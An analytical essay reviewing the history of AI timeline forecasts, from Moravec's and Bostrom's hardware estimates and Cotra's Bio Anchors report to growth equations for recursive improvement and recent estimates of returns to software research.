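In October 1998 he reported that IBM would deliver a machine of 10^13 operations per second in 2000, for $85 million. He judged this in line with Moore's law or slightly ahead of it. That was fair, since the formula gives September 2000 if speed doubles every 12 months and early 2002 if it doubles every 18. In August 2000 he wrote that progress was "somewhat faster than expected", because IBM planned a computer, Blue Gene, that would pass 10^15 by about 2005. Even with annual doublings, the formula gives 2007 for that speed.

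The postscript of October 2005 puts the speed of the fastest machine then running, IBM's Blue Gene/L, at 2.6 × 10^14. Bostrom noted that computers had now overtaken Moravec's estimate of the brain. He didn't mention that the machine had about a quarter of the speed he had relayed five years earlier. Still, top speeds had doubled 7.4 times in just under eight years, or once every 12 to 13 months, so the faster of his two trends had been right up to then.

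The software estimate received no such check. Bostrom had offered "a wild guess" that neuroscience would need fifteen years, until 2012, to learn enough about the brain's basic principles to copy them in a computer. In the second postscript he remarks that software progress is harder to quantify, and in the last two he reports no major breakthrough in general AI. The paper's abstract had promised to outline "the case for believing" that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of the century. In March 2008, ten years after the paper appeared, Bostrom explained that one could also outline a case against, and that he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50 per cent. The paper had given no probability, so until then readers could have taken its dates as his expectation.

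### Moravec's and Vinge's dates

Moravec (2004) also reviewed his own predictions in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, tracing how they had changed since the early 1970s, when he put the brain at about 10^12 operations per second. In 1974 he noted that the price of a transistor was falling a hundredfold each decade, or halving every 18 months. He proposed wiring together a million of the new one-chip computers, each running a million operations per second. He thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme might do this in ten years for a few billion dollars. No such effort came, and by the end of the decade he expected a suitable supercomputer in about 20 years, if people worked as hard on it as the weapons laboratories did on theirs.

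In *Mind Children*, Moravec raised the requirement to 10^13 operations per second and predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. The two dates are consistent with the price halving every 18 months, since a ten-thousandfold fall takes 13.3 halvings, or 20 years. The passage is about hardware, though later writers have sometimes read 2010 as his date for human-level AI. His hardware forecast was too cautious. In 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10^13 operations per second.

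His 1998 estimate of 100 million MIPS raised the target tenfold, but the expected date for a $1,000 computer stayed at about 2030 because prices had begun to fall faster. Moravec (1998) reports in *Power and Presence* that computing power per dollar doubled every two years in the 1970s and every year by 1997, when a personal computer ran at just over 100 MIPS. The target was a million times faster, or 20 doublings away. That gives 2017 if each doubling takes one year and 2027 if each takes 18 months, so the "2020s" in his journal paper allowed for some slowing. By 2020 a single V100, the graphics processor in Carlsmith's example, performed about 10^14 arithmetic operations per second. These operations are simpler than the general-purpose instructions Moravec was counting, but his forecast was not far off.

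Moravec moved his date for intelligence much further than his date for hardware. In April 1998 he told a commenter that he was working patiently "towards AI around 2020". Soon after, in *Rise of the Robots*, an article for general readers, he kept the computing requirement at 10^14 instructions per second but expected such computers to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050, 30 years later than before.

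In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, based on the steady progress of hardware and without estimating how much computing a mind needs. The writer Charles Platt had remarked to him that enthusiasts had been saying "thirty years" for thirty years, so Vinge added that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. At 18 months per doubling, computing increases a hundred-thousandfold over those 25 years. Without a figure for what a mind needs, the hardware trend can't show when in that period the event would come.

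### Does intelligence follow when the hardware arrives?

The formula predicts when a sufficiently powerful machine will exist. To turn that into a date for AI, Moravec and Bostrom argued that hardware had always been the obstacle. *Power and Presence* calls the years from 1960 to 1990 "the long stall". AI laboratories used $10 million computers in the mid-1960s and $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s. Computing power per dollar doubled ten times, but laboratories spent a thousandth as much on each machine, so the typical AI program still ran at 1 MIPS, which Moravec considered barely enough for an insect. In the 1990s, the machines on researchers' desks passed 10 and later 100 MIPS, and computers began to read text and recognise speech. Bostrom concluded that past failure was no evidence against future success, because the hardware limits that caused it were about to disappear.

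Hanson raised two objections in the journal's published commentary of March 1998. First, he asked whose computer was supposed to set the pace of AI progress. If it was the typical researcher's, funders could speed up AI by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. If it was the most powerful computer available to any AI researcher, Moravec needed to show that this one had stalled as well, and he had not. Second, Hanson questioned the choice of examples. Progress had kept up with processor speed in chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting, but many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they thought processors limited them. They had chosen problems where they thought the limit was how much a program knew, so Moravec's examples are weak evidence about the fields he left out.

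On the question about computers, Moravec replied from experience that AI had never had the money for a real supercomputer. Several laboratories did receive a Connection Machine, a computer with thousands of small processors, but when he spent a sabbatical in 1992 trying to run his robot program on one, he never got more than about 40 MIPS, compared with 20 on his desktop workstation. He also calculated that pooling all the equipment at 1 per cent of the sites would give each of them a hundred times the power and a lead of about seven years, which is correct if power doubles every year. But he thought the political fallout would cut funding by 90 per cent.

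Hanson replied that the plan would still be worthwhile by Moravec's own logic. Sharing a tenth of the money among a hundredth of the researchers would give each ten times as much, which was still worth more than three years. Moravec partly conceded, writing that in extreme cases "other bottlenecks would come to the fore", but he believed computer power was the pacing factor under current circumstances.

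Moravec gave less of an answer about knowledge. He said that intuition needs "Teraops as well as Terabytes of accumulated knowledge", and Hanson asked whether faster hardware would also speed up the gathering of those terabytes. Moravec came close to conceding the point, replying that larger systems would need much more experimentation and data gathering, which he hoped a commercial robot industry would supply. In April, Wlodzislaw Duch, a researcher in Toruń, added the example of Japan's fifth-generation computer project, which had advertised how many logical inferences its machines would make per second but achieved little. Moravec replied that human brains are only a thousand times the size of a mouse's, while AI researchers had been trying to make do with a hundred-millionth of a human brain's computing power.

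Another commenter, the systems architect Dan Clemmensen, thought the hardware might already exist. He guessed that $6,000 worth of reprogrammable chips could give a desktop computer the power of Deep Blue, 3 million MIPS, for tasks other than chess. If so, he wrote, human-level AI was "merely" a matter of programming. He may have been right about the chips, but his conclusion doesn't follow, because the machine would still have been five doublings short of Moravec's requirement of 100 million MIPS. Moravec's reply did not mention the gap.

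### Moravec's four funding scenarios

On 28 March Moravec turned his intuition into a small model. It assumed that a researcher costs $100,000 a year, as does a workstation with support. The workstation starts at 100 MIPS, the price of computing halves every year, and human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS. In the first scenario, a thousand researchers with a workstation each cost $200 million a year and reach human-level AI in year 20. The other three scenarios had fewer researchers with faster machines, and Moravec calculated how much sooner the hardware would be ready.

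The budget doesn't add up. With half the researchers gone and double the computing for the other half, the annual bill is $50 million for salaries and $100 million for computers. That leaves the fired researchers' $50 million in salaries unspent. The same error occurs in each of the later scenarios.

| Researchers kept | Computing each, in Moravec's version | Annual cost of that | Computing each if they spend all $200 million | Moravec's year for AI | Year on the full budget |
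|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1× | $200 million | 1× | 20 | 20 |
| 500 | 2× | $150 million | 3× | 19 | 18.4 |
| 125 | 8× | $112.5 million | 15× | 17 | 16.1 |
| 10 | 100× | $101 million | 199× | 14 | 12.4 |

The slip is harmless because it at most halves the computing available, which shifts the date by no more than one doubling, or a year. Moravec also rounded 13.4 up to 14 in the last row. If anything, the corrected figures make firing people look slightly more attractive than he intended.

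Moravec did not believe in the plan. He argued that ten people could not do enough trial and error in 14 years, because many contributions depend on luck, and luck depends on "having enough lottery tickets". Hanson called this the start of a model. To finish it, Moravec would need what economists call a production function, here a formula for the rate of successful trials given the number of researchers and the speed of their machines. Without one, the model has no penalty for starting late. Hanson noted that if a project could add unlimited researchers without them getting in one another's way, the best plan would be to stop all research at once and hire millions of people when the hardware became cheap enough. Nobody supplied the production function, and the dispute ended there.

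The choice of computer matters at least as much as the choice of brain estimate. A $10 million machine and a $1,000 one are 13 doublings apart, while Bostrom's lower and upper bounds for the brain are only ten apart. Bostrom noticed this and allowed up to ten years for the power of the best supercomputers to reach AI researchers. When a commenter asked why nobody simply bought a supercomputer for AI, Moravec said it would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and nobody with that much money saw the need. He preferred to wait, since time multiplied computing power exponentially while money bought "merely linear increases". That is true of a single purchase, but it stopped being a guide to the future once companies began to multiply their spending every year.

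### From the speed of a brain to the cost of training

Bostrom and Moravec compared the speed of a brain with the speed of a machine, which tells us whether the machine could run a human-level program that already exists. Modern AI systems acquire their abilities in training, when computers adjust a network's internal numbers using a vast number of examples, so forecasters now estimate how many operations the whole training run will take. A brain working at Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP per second performs about 10^24 FLOP in its first 30 years. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. If machines learned as efficiently as people do, training a human-level AI would have taken about ten times as much computation as training GPT-3.

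*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026), a retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the method of Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, usually called Bio Anchors. Cotra made several guesses at the computing required for training, each based on something in biology, and combined them in a weighted average. Some started from the brain's computing power and varied the length of the tasks the machine would have to learn to plan. The largest added up the computation in every animal brain in evolutionary history, nearly all of which belonged to nematode worms. (Alexander gives that anchor as 10^45 FLOP, while a comment on *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a review of criticisms of it, gives 10^41.) Cotra then projected the growth of "effective compute", which is the amount of computing in a training run multiplied by a factor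 for more efficient algorithms. The projection reached the requirement in the early 2050s.

Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that the method could not work, whatever numbers were used. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AI by asking when computers will have 20 watts to use, because brains and computers clearly use energy in entirely different ways. He argued that they probably use computation in different ways too, and that we fail to see this only because we understand so little about how either would produce intelligence. In his view, how much computing AI needs depends on how much its builders know, and we can't learn that from biology. He also thought the date was too late, because he expected researchers to find new methods if the existing ones were going to take until the 2050s.

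Karnofsky (2021), in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, defended the report as a tool for informing forecasts and said it was not meant to generate a complete forecast. That is a reasonable use, but because the report gives a median date, people will quote it for that date.

### What the retrospectives of 2026 found

Alexander concludes that Cotra's framework was right but one input ruined the answer. She predicted the growth in data-centre spending quite well. But she assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30 per cent more efficient each year, and the actual gain was about 200 per cent, a tripling. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* likewise reports that models become three times cheaper to develop each year. Over ten years, 30 per cent annual growth multiplies efficiency by 14, while tripling each year multiplies it by 59,000.

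Cotra's figure came mainly from a 2020 paper on image recognition by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that the computing needed to match a 2012 program had fallen 44-fold in seven years. It had halved every 16 months, which means efficiency grew by 68 per cent a year. Cotra suspected that progress towards a much broader goal would be slower, so she lowered the rate. The paper's rate was already too low, and her adjustment increased the error. According to Alexander, later research found that efficiency improves far faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching the 2012 program had become an easy task. Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

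Computing power has been growing 3.6-fold a year, doubling every six or seven months. Improvements in algorithms bring the growth in effective compute to 10.7-fold a year. Alexander says Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold. *Takeoff Speeds Update*, which revises a later, similar model by Tom Davidson, raises that model's figure from 2.5-fold to about 12-fold.

The date depends heavily on how fast effective compute grows. Alexander describes the gap between the AI of 2020 and the requirement as about twelve orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows at a constant 2.5-fold a year, it closes that gap by 2050. At 3.6-fold it does so by 2042, and at 10.7-fold or 12-fold by 2031 or 2032. The real models let the rates change over time, but they give similar dates. Cotra's median was 2053 and Davidson's was 2043, and both Alexander's source and *Takeoff Speeds Update* get about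 2030 from the corrected rates.

Some readers had noticed the weakness early. The blogger Nostalgebraist remarked, almost in passing, that the algorithm forecast rested on a single paper. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, thought progress would be faster, and pointed out that the model used single fixed values for very uncertain quantities, which made it overconfident. Bio Anchors gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as the ones Alexander now considers typical.

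Bostock (2026), in *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, replied within days that Yudkowsky had been right about the method as well as the date. A product of rough guesses is reliable only if each guess is roughly right, and in Bostock's view everyone should have seen from the nematodes that these guesses had little to do with the subject. Alexander had argued that the extreme anchors cancel out, leaving a sensible one in the middle. Bostock compared this to an economist whose growth forecast includes the Second Coming at one end and generous aliens at the other, and argued that such an economist should be replaced even if the extremes cancel out.

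Bostock and Alexander also disagree about whether the new method Yudkowsky expected has arrived. Since 2024, developers have improved results by letting trained models compute for longer on each problem. Bostock thinks this is the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. Alexander thinks it is too small to count, and credits Yudkowsky only with the broader argument that some method or other would bring AI sooner.

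Alexander treats the corrected model's date of 2030 as a sign that the framework was sound, because it agrees with what other forecasters now expect. Neither side dwells on the weakness in this argument, which is that those forecasters look at the same trends in computing and algorithms. Their agreement is therefore not independent evidence that the requirement was right.

In *Open Thread 422*, Alexander passed on a reader's more specific criticism of the requirement. The reader, David Schneider-Joseph, questioned Cotra's estimate that the AI methods of 2020 were about 300 times less efficient than the brain. She had based it on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these have nothing to do with the state of AI in 2020, and would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040. But even at Cotra's own rate of 30 per cent a year, algorithms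 improve 190-fold in 20 years. A requirement "given 2020 knowledge" that would have been the same in 2000 is therefore uncertain by a factor of at least 190, and by a factor of billions at the rate Epoch AI reports. This puts numbers on Yudkowsky's objection, and Alexander wondered whether everyone had missed the problem.

Some forecasters have since kept the formula without the biological estimates. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes a model that still estimates when effective compute will reach a required level. It bases that level on measurements by METR, an organisation that tests how long a programming task AI systems can complete, measured by the time a person would need.

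## Equations for runaway machine improvement

Moravec and Bostrom assumed that computer speed would keep doubling at the same pace regardless of what the machines could do. That assumption becomes doubtful once machines can do research, because they can then work on their own successors. Between 1985 and 2005, Ray Solomonoff, Yudkowsky, Moravec and Kurzweil each expressed this feedback as a series or an equation. All four found versions that reach infinity at a definite date, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity.

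### Solomonoff's two equations

Solomonoff, a physicist by training, had worked since the 1950s on getting machines to learn from examples. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), he asked what would happen after someone built a machine that could do computer science as well as a person. Its owners could buy more copies, and the copies would help make computers cheaper, so the next year's money would buy even more.

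In his model, *c* is the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, and *x* is the amount of computing a dollar buys. Both change over time and start at 1, when the community is all human. Spending on artificial researchers stays at a constant rate *R*. At *R* = 1, a year's spending would buy the equivalent of the whole human community at the starting price.

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

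The first equation describes the purchase of new researchers. In the second, the price of computing falls faster when more researchers work on it. Solomonoff believed that the human community alone doubled *x* every four years, so he set *A* = (ln 2)/4 = 0.1733.

Dividing one equation by the other removes time and leaves c dc = (R/A) dx. Integrating from the starting values gives (c² − 1)/2 = (R/A)(x − 1), and putting this back into the first equation gives

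dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

For large *c* the growth rate is proportional to c², and *c* reaches infinity after a finite time *T*. If *R* is greater than A/2, then with k = √(2R/A − 1),

T = (2/Ak) arctan k

If *R* is smaller than A/2, then with m = √(1 − 2R/A),

T = (1/Am) ln[(1 + m)/(1 − m)]

An online transcription of the essay gives slightly longer times than these formulas do.

| R | T in the essay, years | T from the formulas, years |
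|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 | 4.52 |
| 0.1 | 11.11 | 11.00 |
| 0.01 | 21.51 | 21.38 |

The differences of 0.10, 0.11 and 0.13 years are too regular to be typing errors. They are about what we would expect if Solomonoff had a computer add up the growth in steps of a hundredth of a year. Each step would use the growth rate at its start, so the total would lag slightly behind the true curve. This calculation error doesn't affect the argument.

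To get a date, Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985. If the price halved every four years, it would fall a thousandfold in 40 years, so ten thousand such machines would cost $100 million in 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on would make *R* = 0.1, and the equation would reach infinity 11 years later, in 2036.

He did not expect an actual infinity. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean that the equations have stopped being valid, and he instead predicted a community at least 100 times as large as the human one. This prediction is less cautious than it looks, because it still requires the equation to hold almost until the infinity. In his model the community takes 5.3 years to double and 9.8 years to grow tenfold, and it passes a hundredfold only about six weeks before the infinity.

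The four-year halving time was too long, at least twice what Moravec's figures imply. With a halving time of 18 months, the thousandfold fall in price takes 15 years instead of 40, and *T* for *R* = 0.1 drops from 11 years to 5.6.

Solomonoff revised two other inputs in a set of "afterthoughts" to the essay. He thought his price for brain-equivalent hardware might be too low by a factor of 3 to 10, which at his own halving time would delay everything by 6 to 13 years. He also thought he had overestimated the size of the machine needed to match the whole community, by at least as much and probably far more. Two scientists who talk to each other get more done than two who work alone, and the parts of one large machine would communicate better than any two people can. He expected the two corrections to partly cancel. But if, as the second correction implies, a machine *n* times as large does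 much more than *n* times the research, then the rate of improvement is no longer proportional to *c*, and the second equation is wrong too.

### Yudkowsky's four years

Yudkowsky's version, in "Staring into the Singularity" and in posts to the Extropians list, needs no calculus. Computing speed doubles every two years. Suppose that the researchers are themselves programs running on these computers, and that a doubling always takes them two years of their own, subjective time. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the next takes one calendar year, and the one after that takes six months. The total is

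2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

The sum is correct, but it assumes that the researchers move to faster machines only when a doubling is complete. If they benefit from every small improvement immediately, the speed *s* follows ds/dt = (ln 2/2)s² and becomes infinite after 2/ln 2 ≈ 2.9 years.

Hanson answered the series on the list on 17 November 1996, in two lines. He wrote that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky would need a more detailed argument that it doubles every two *subjective* years. The next day Eugene Leitl, another subscriber, disputed the starting point. Leitl wrote that computers were already in "the saturation zone", with memory hardly getting faster, and that progress would now come in jumps. This was a poor forecast, since supercomputer speeds kept doubling for more than two decades. Hanson's second line raised the harder question. The record covered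 how fast human researchers had improved computers in calendar time, but those researchers had always thought at the same speed, so it could not show whether faster thinking would bring faster progress.

### Moravec's and Kurzweil's versions

In a short web page, *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) used two quantities, world knowledge *W* and computer speed *V*. He supposed that each addition to knowledge multiplies speed, so that V = exp(W). If people produce all the knowledge at a constant rate, dW/dt = 1, and speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers produce all the knowledge, at a rate proportional to their speed, then dW/dt = V. The solution is V = −1/t, which rises slowly for a long time and reaches infinity at t = 0. In the version Moravec considered most realistic, people go on working while the computers catch up, so dW/dt = 1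 + V, and speed still reaches infinity in a finite time.

He then argued that his own starting point, V = exp(W), was "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its effect, and searching a larger store of knowledge takes more computing. He tried weaker links between knowledge and speed. With V = W², the solution is W = tan(t), which still reaches infinity, at t = π/2, while V = W gives only exponential growth. He could not solve the cases in between and guessed that growth there might be too fast for any computer to calculate.

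Hal Finney, a programmer who often posted on the Extropians list, objected in November 1999 that knowledge could not keep growing in proportion to total computing power, because returns would diminish and coordinating all the computers and people would take more and more effort. Finney did not estimate the size of these losses. If knowledge grows at a rate of V^q instead of V, and V = W², then dW/dt = W^(2q), and the singularity disappears only if *q* is a half or less, while milder losses would only postpone it.

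Moravec solved the cases in between four years later. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, replaced the earlier page with a single equation:

dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n), with x = 1 at t = 0

Its solution is x = (n/(n − t))^n, which becomes infinite at t = n. When n = 1, the equation's exponent is 2 and x becomes infinite at t = 1. A larger *n* brings the equation's exponent closer to 1 and delays the singularity, but x still becomes infinite at a finite time. Moravec had expected an exponent of 2 to give tame growth, and was surprised that "merely setting it to 2 produced a singularity". He also looked for growth laws that only just avoid one. The equation dx/dt = x(1 + ln x) gives x = exp(e^t − 1), a double exponential, which grows extremely fast but is finite at every date. Squaring the factor in brackets produces a singularity again.

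Kurzweil (2005), in the book appendix *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, used the same two symbols as Moravec. He first assumed that computing speed is proportional to knowledge (W), which gives exponential growth. He then let spending on computing grow exponentially too, which gives double exponential growth. He noted that dW/dt = W^a leads to a singularity for any *a* above 1, but he preferred the double exponential because it fitted past data and because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a universe with finite matter and energy. By his count, computing power had doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle, and every year by 2005.

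Kurzweil also derived the double exponential from dW/dt = W + W ln W, which is Moravec's borderline equation. He took the logarithm from an estimate of how a network's value grows with its number of users, but gave no evidence that knowledge behaves like a network. The appendix prints the solution as exp(e^t) instead of Moravec's correct exp(e^t − 1). This harmless error makes the printed curve too high by a constant factor of 2.7.

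The claim that doubling times keep shrinking is easier to test. Kurzweil's fitted curve implies a doubling time of about 11 months by 2023. The speed of the fastest supercomputer doubled every 12 to 13 months up to 2005, but only about every 16 or 17 months from then until 2020. Top speed is a different measure from speed per dollar, but on this evidence the doubling time had begun to lengthen.

### One exponent decides the outcome

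All these models are close relatives of dx/dt = kx^p, where *p* is the exponent and *k* sets the initial pace. If *p* is greater than 1, the solution reaches infinity at

T = 1/((p − 1)k)

when *x* starts at 1. If *p* equals 1 the growth is exponential, and if *p* is less than 1 it is slower than exponential. The reason for the dividing line is easiest to see from doubling times. With *p* above 1, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the last one took, so the times add up to a finite total, as in Yudkowsky's series. With *p* equal to 1 each doubling takes as long as the last, and with *p* below 1 it takes longer.

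Solomonoff's equation for *c*, the continuous form of Yudkowsky's series and Moravec's V = exp(W) all have an exponent of 2. In Solomonoff's model, the exponent is 2 for the size of the community and 1.5 for computing per dollar, but both are above 1. The exponent of 2 comes from assuming that a fixed amount of research keeps computers improving at a constant percentage rate forever, and that research increases in direct proportion to computing power. None of the four writers had measured either relationship.

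Small changes in the exponent have very large effects, but only after a long time. The table shows the growth of a quantity that starts at 1 and at first doubles every two years.

| Exponent | After 6 years | After 15 years | After 29 years | Infinity reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 66 | 1,050 | never |
| 1 | 8 | 181 | 23,000 | never |
| 1.1 | 10.3 | 1,500 | past infinity | after 28.9 years |
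| 2 | past infinity | past infinity | past infinity | after 2.9 years |

Six years of data accurate to a factor of two are not enough to distinguish an exponent of 0.9 from one of 1.1, although 0.9 leads to a thousandfold increase in 29 years and 1.1 leads to infinity. A forecast fitted to all of economic history uses a longer record, but its exponent is just as hard to determine.

### Hanson's objections of September 1998

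In September 1998, members of the Extropians list debated Vinge's essay for two weeks as part of *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, which Hanson edited. Vinge had argued that faster minds would make faster progress. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, paraphrased this as a claim that rates of progress increase with the speed of the processors involved, and compared it with the record of economic growth. From a hundred thousand years ago until a century ago, progress had sped up greatly while the processors (human brains) ran at the same speed. Over the last century, computer processors had become vastly faster, but the rate of progress had not increased much.

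Finney replied that many things affect progress, so it could have sped up in the past for other reasons, and there might still be too little computer power to make a difference. If computers kept multiplying, he argued, they would do most of the world's thinking within a few decades. Hanson answered that even then the total would double only about every two years, which might not be fast enough for Vinge's scenario. Hanson's answer left out the feedback, because it assumed that computing power would keep growing at its present rate after machines took over the research.

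The stronger of the two objections is that processors got faster without speeding up progress. A defender has to explain why processor speed would start to matter only when computers replaced the researchers. The other objection is that progress sped up before there were computers, while the speed of human brains stayed the same. This counts against processor speed as the sole cause of progress, but population growth could explain it by adding more brains. That fits Solomonoff's model, in which the size of the research community matters.

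On 18 September, in *Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, Hanson (1998) called Yudkowsky's series the nearest thing to a coherent argument for explosive growth that he had seen. He couldn't tell whose computing power was supposed to set the pace. If it was all of humanity's, hardware should have been improving three times as fast as in 1930, because the world's population had tripled, but it was not. If it was that of hardware researchers alone, their numbers had grown over half a century without a matching fall in the doubling time. He asked whether anyone had figures on this. He also doubted that doubling the number of researchers next year would halve the doubling time. Hanson made several sign errors in the message. For example, he wrote that hardware doubling times "have tracked" population growth, when the argument requires the opposite, and that the doubling times of 1700 were "near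 zero", when they were extremely long. He corrected both when he republished it.

The same day, Damien Sullivan asked the related question of why the loop in Yudkowsky's argument should become explosive instead of staying exponential. Engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next, so the loop had been running for years.

Yudkowsky wrote that the series was an illustration of positive feedback. He conceded that as an actual scenario it did "not describe a plausible situation", because nothing justified continuing the doublings for ever or giving AIs exactly the abilities of human researchers. He still regarded it as a minimum, since it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought. Hanson replied that a lower bound also needs defending, because the scenario might be too pessimistic about what it left out and far too optimistic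 about the rest.

Hanson had asked for a technical analysis, and Yudkowsky declined to write one. He argued that growth equations had never predicted the course of human history, and that putting his rough models in "impressive mathematical uniforms they are not entitled to wear" would mislead readers. His objection to false precision was fair, but it left the size of the effect to intuition. When Burch suggested that nobody understood intelligence well enough for such an analysis, Hanson answered that there were many reasonable ways to define intelligence precisely and that people who expected a singularity had not tried to use them.

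*Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5*, which Yudkowsky issued in May 2001, after the concession, still includes the question of what happens "when computer-based AIs are doing the research". Seven years after the exchange, Papworth's blog post *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (2005) quoted the essay's opening lines, in which speed doubles every two years, then every two years of work, then every two subjective years. Readers of the post would not have learned there that Yudkowsky thought the series implausible as a scenario.

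### Engineers who run on their own chips

Ten years later, Yudkowsky gave Hanson and Sullivan a better answer in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), which distinguished engineers who use computers from engineers who *are* computer programs. He suggested that giving engineers at Intel, a chip maker, computers from ten years in the past or ten years in the future might change the doubling time from 18 months to 19 or 17, because the computers on their desks do not limit how fast they work. If the engineers ran on the chips, making the chips 64 times faster would make progress 64 times faster as seen from outside.

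In symbols, he supposed that computer speed is an exponential function of the subjective time *y* that researchers have spent. Subjective time passes at the speed of the computers, so

dy/dt = e^y, which gives y = −ln(C − t)

where *C* is the date of the infinity. This is Moravec's dW/dt = V with different letters, and in terms of speed it has the same exponent of 2. Yudkowsky now stated the assumptions, which include robots and sensors that speed up along with the researchers. He also showed how to replace the exponential with any other record of progress. If chips would have stagnated for ten years under human engineers, they stagnate for ten subjective years under the programs. Had the programs started at human speed in 2008 and become 256 times faster before the stall, it would last two weeks of calendar time.

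This explains why faster processors had not sped up progress before 1998. Human thought was the bottleneck, and its speed was constant. This explanation does not show that the exponent would be 2 once the bottleneck was gone. Yudkowsky himself said the scenario was not "the tiniest bit realistic", mainly because it covers faster minds and ignores smarter ones. One commenter said that nobody could design modern chips on 1998 hardware because the simulations are too large. Yudkowsky replied that Intel would use clusters of old machines at little extra cost, though he conceded that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be a problem. Hanson commented that the model was "extremely stark" and left out things that even the simplest growth models contain.

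In a 2013 report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky moved closer to what Hanson had asked for. He called the central question "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much thinking power a mind gains by using its thinking to improve itself. He discussed evidence from human evolution, Moore's law and computer chess, but did not estimate the exponent. He proposed that each side write down its return curves and say which ones it thinks are inconsistent with the historical evidence.

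### What chess ratings can show

Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, used chess to argue that the returns might be too low for an explosion. In a January 2018 post on the Princeton CITP blog, he plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since the 1980s. The ratings had risen in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power and algorithmic efficiency had both grown exponentially. He reasoned that if designing machines is like playing chess, the rate of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of intelligence, and intelligence after time *T* grows only like *T* log *T*, barely faster than a straight line.

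The mathematics is right, but the straight line depends on the scale. Chess ratings use the Elo system, in which a lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64 per cent and every additional 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Moravec's model V = exp(W) has the same shape as Felten's graph, with *W* rising in a straight line while computing power grows exponentially, but it reaches infinity if research is proportional to computing power. Choosing between the two accounts requires knowing whether a machine's research output increases with its rating or with its computing power. Felten said that nobody can be sure whether machine design is like chess, and that those who predict an explosion should have to show that it is not.

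### Measuring the returns to research

In 2020, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues, answered Hanson's question about the number of hardware researchers. It found that doubling the density of chips took more than 18 times as much research effort as it had in the early 1970s. So a fixed amount of research does not produce improvement at a constant percentage rate, and one of the two assumptions behind the exponent of 2 is false.

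Growth economists allow for this with an extra term. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, writes the equation as

dA/dt = δR^λ A^(1−β)

where *A* is the level of AI technology, *R* is now the amount of research and δ is a constant. When λ is below 1, researchers duplicate some of one another's work. A larger β means that ideas get harder to find faster. Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that software twice as efficient runs twice as many researchers. Then *R* is proportional to *A*, and the equation becomes dA/dt ∝ A^(1+λ−β). The exponent is greater than 1 exactly when λ is greater than β.

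Researchers therefore try to measure the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. If nobody duplicates work (λ = 1), the exponent is 2 − 1/r. The early models correspond to β = 0, where ideas never get harder to find and r is infinite. Bloom's figures imply an r of about 5 for chips, because density doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times. That lowers the exponent from 2 to about 1.8. Hanson was therefore right about the trend, but on these numbers it would delay the point at which Yudkowsky's model reaches infinity by less than a year.

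New chips also need factories, which take years to build, while a company can use better software almost at once. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) therefore concentrates on software. Its co-authors include academics and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, two companies that are automating their own research.

Published estimates for software are much lower than 5. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* (2024) used the chess program Stockfish, whose developers measure how much each change adds to its rating. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) used computer vision. Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) covered vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Tadepalli's paper compares most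 of these figures with its own.

| Source | Field | Central estimate of r | Range | Exponent if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | 0.80 |
| Tadepalli | mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 1.07 |
| Davidson and Houlden | vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.17 |
| Ho and Whitfill | vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | 1.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | 1.47 |

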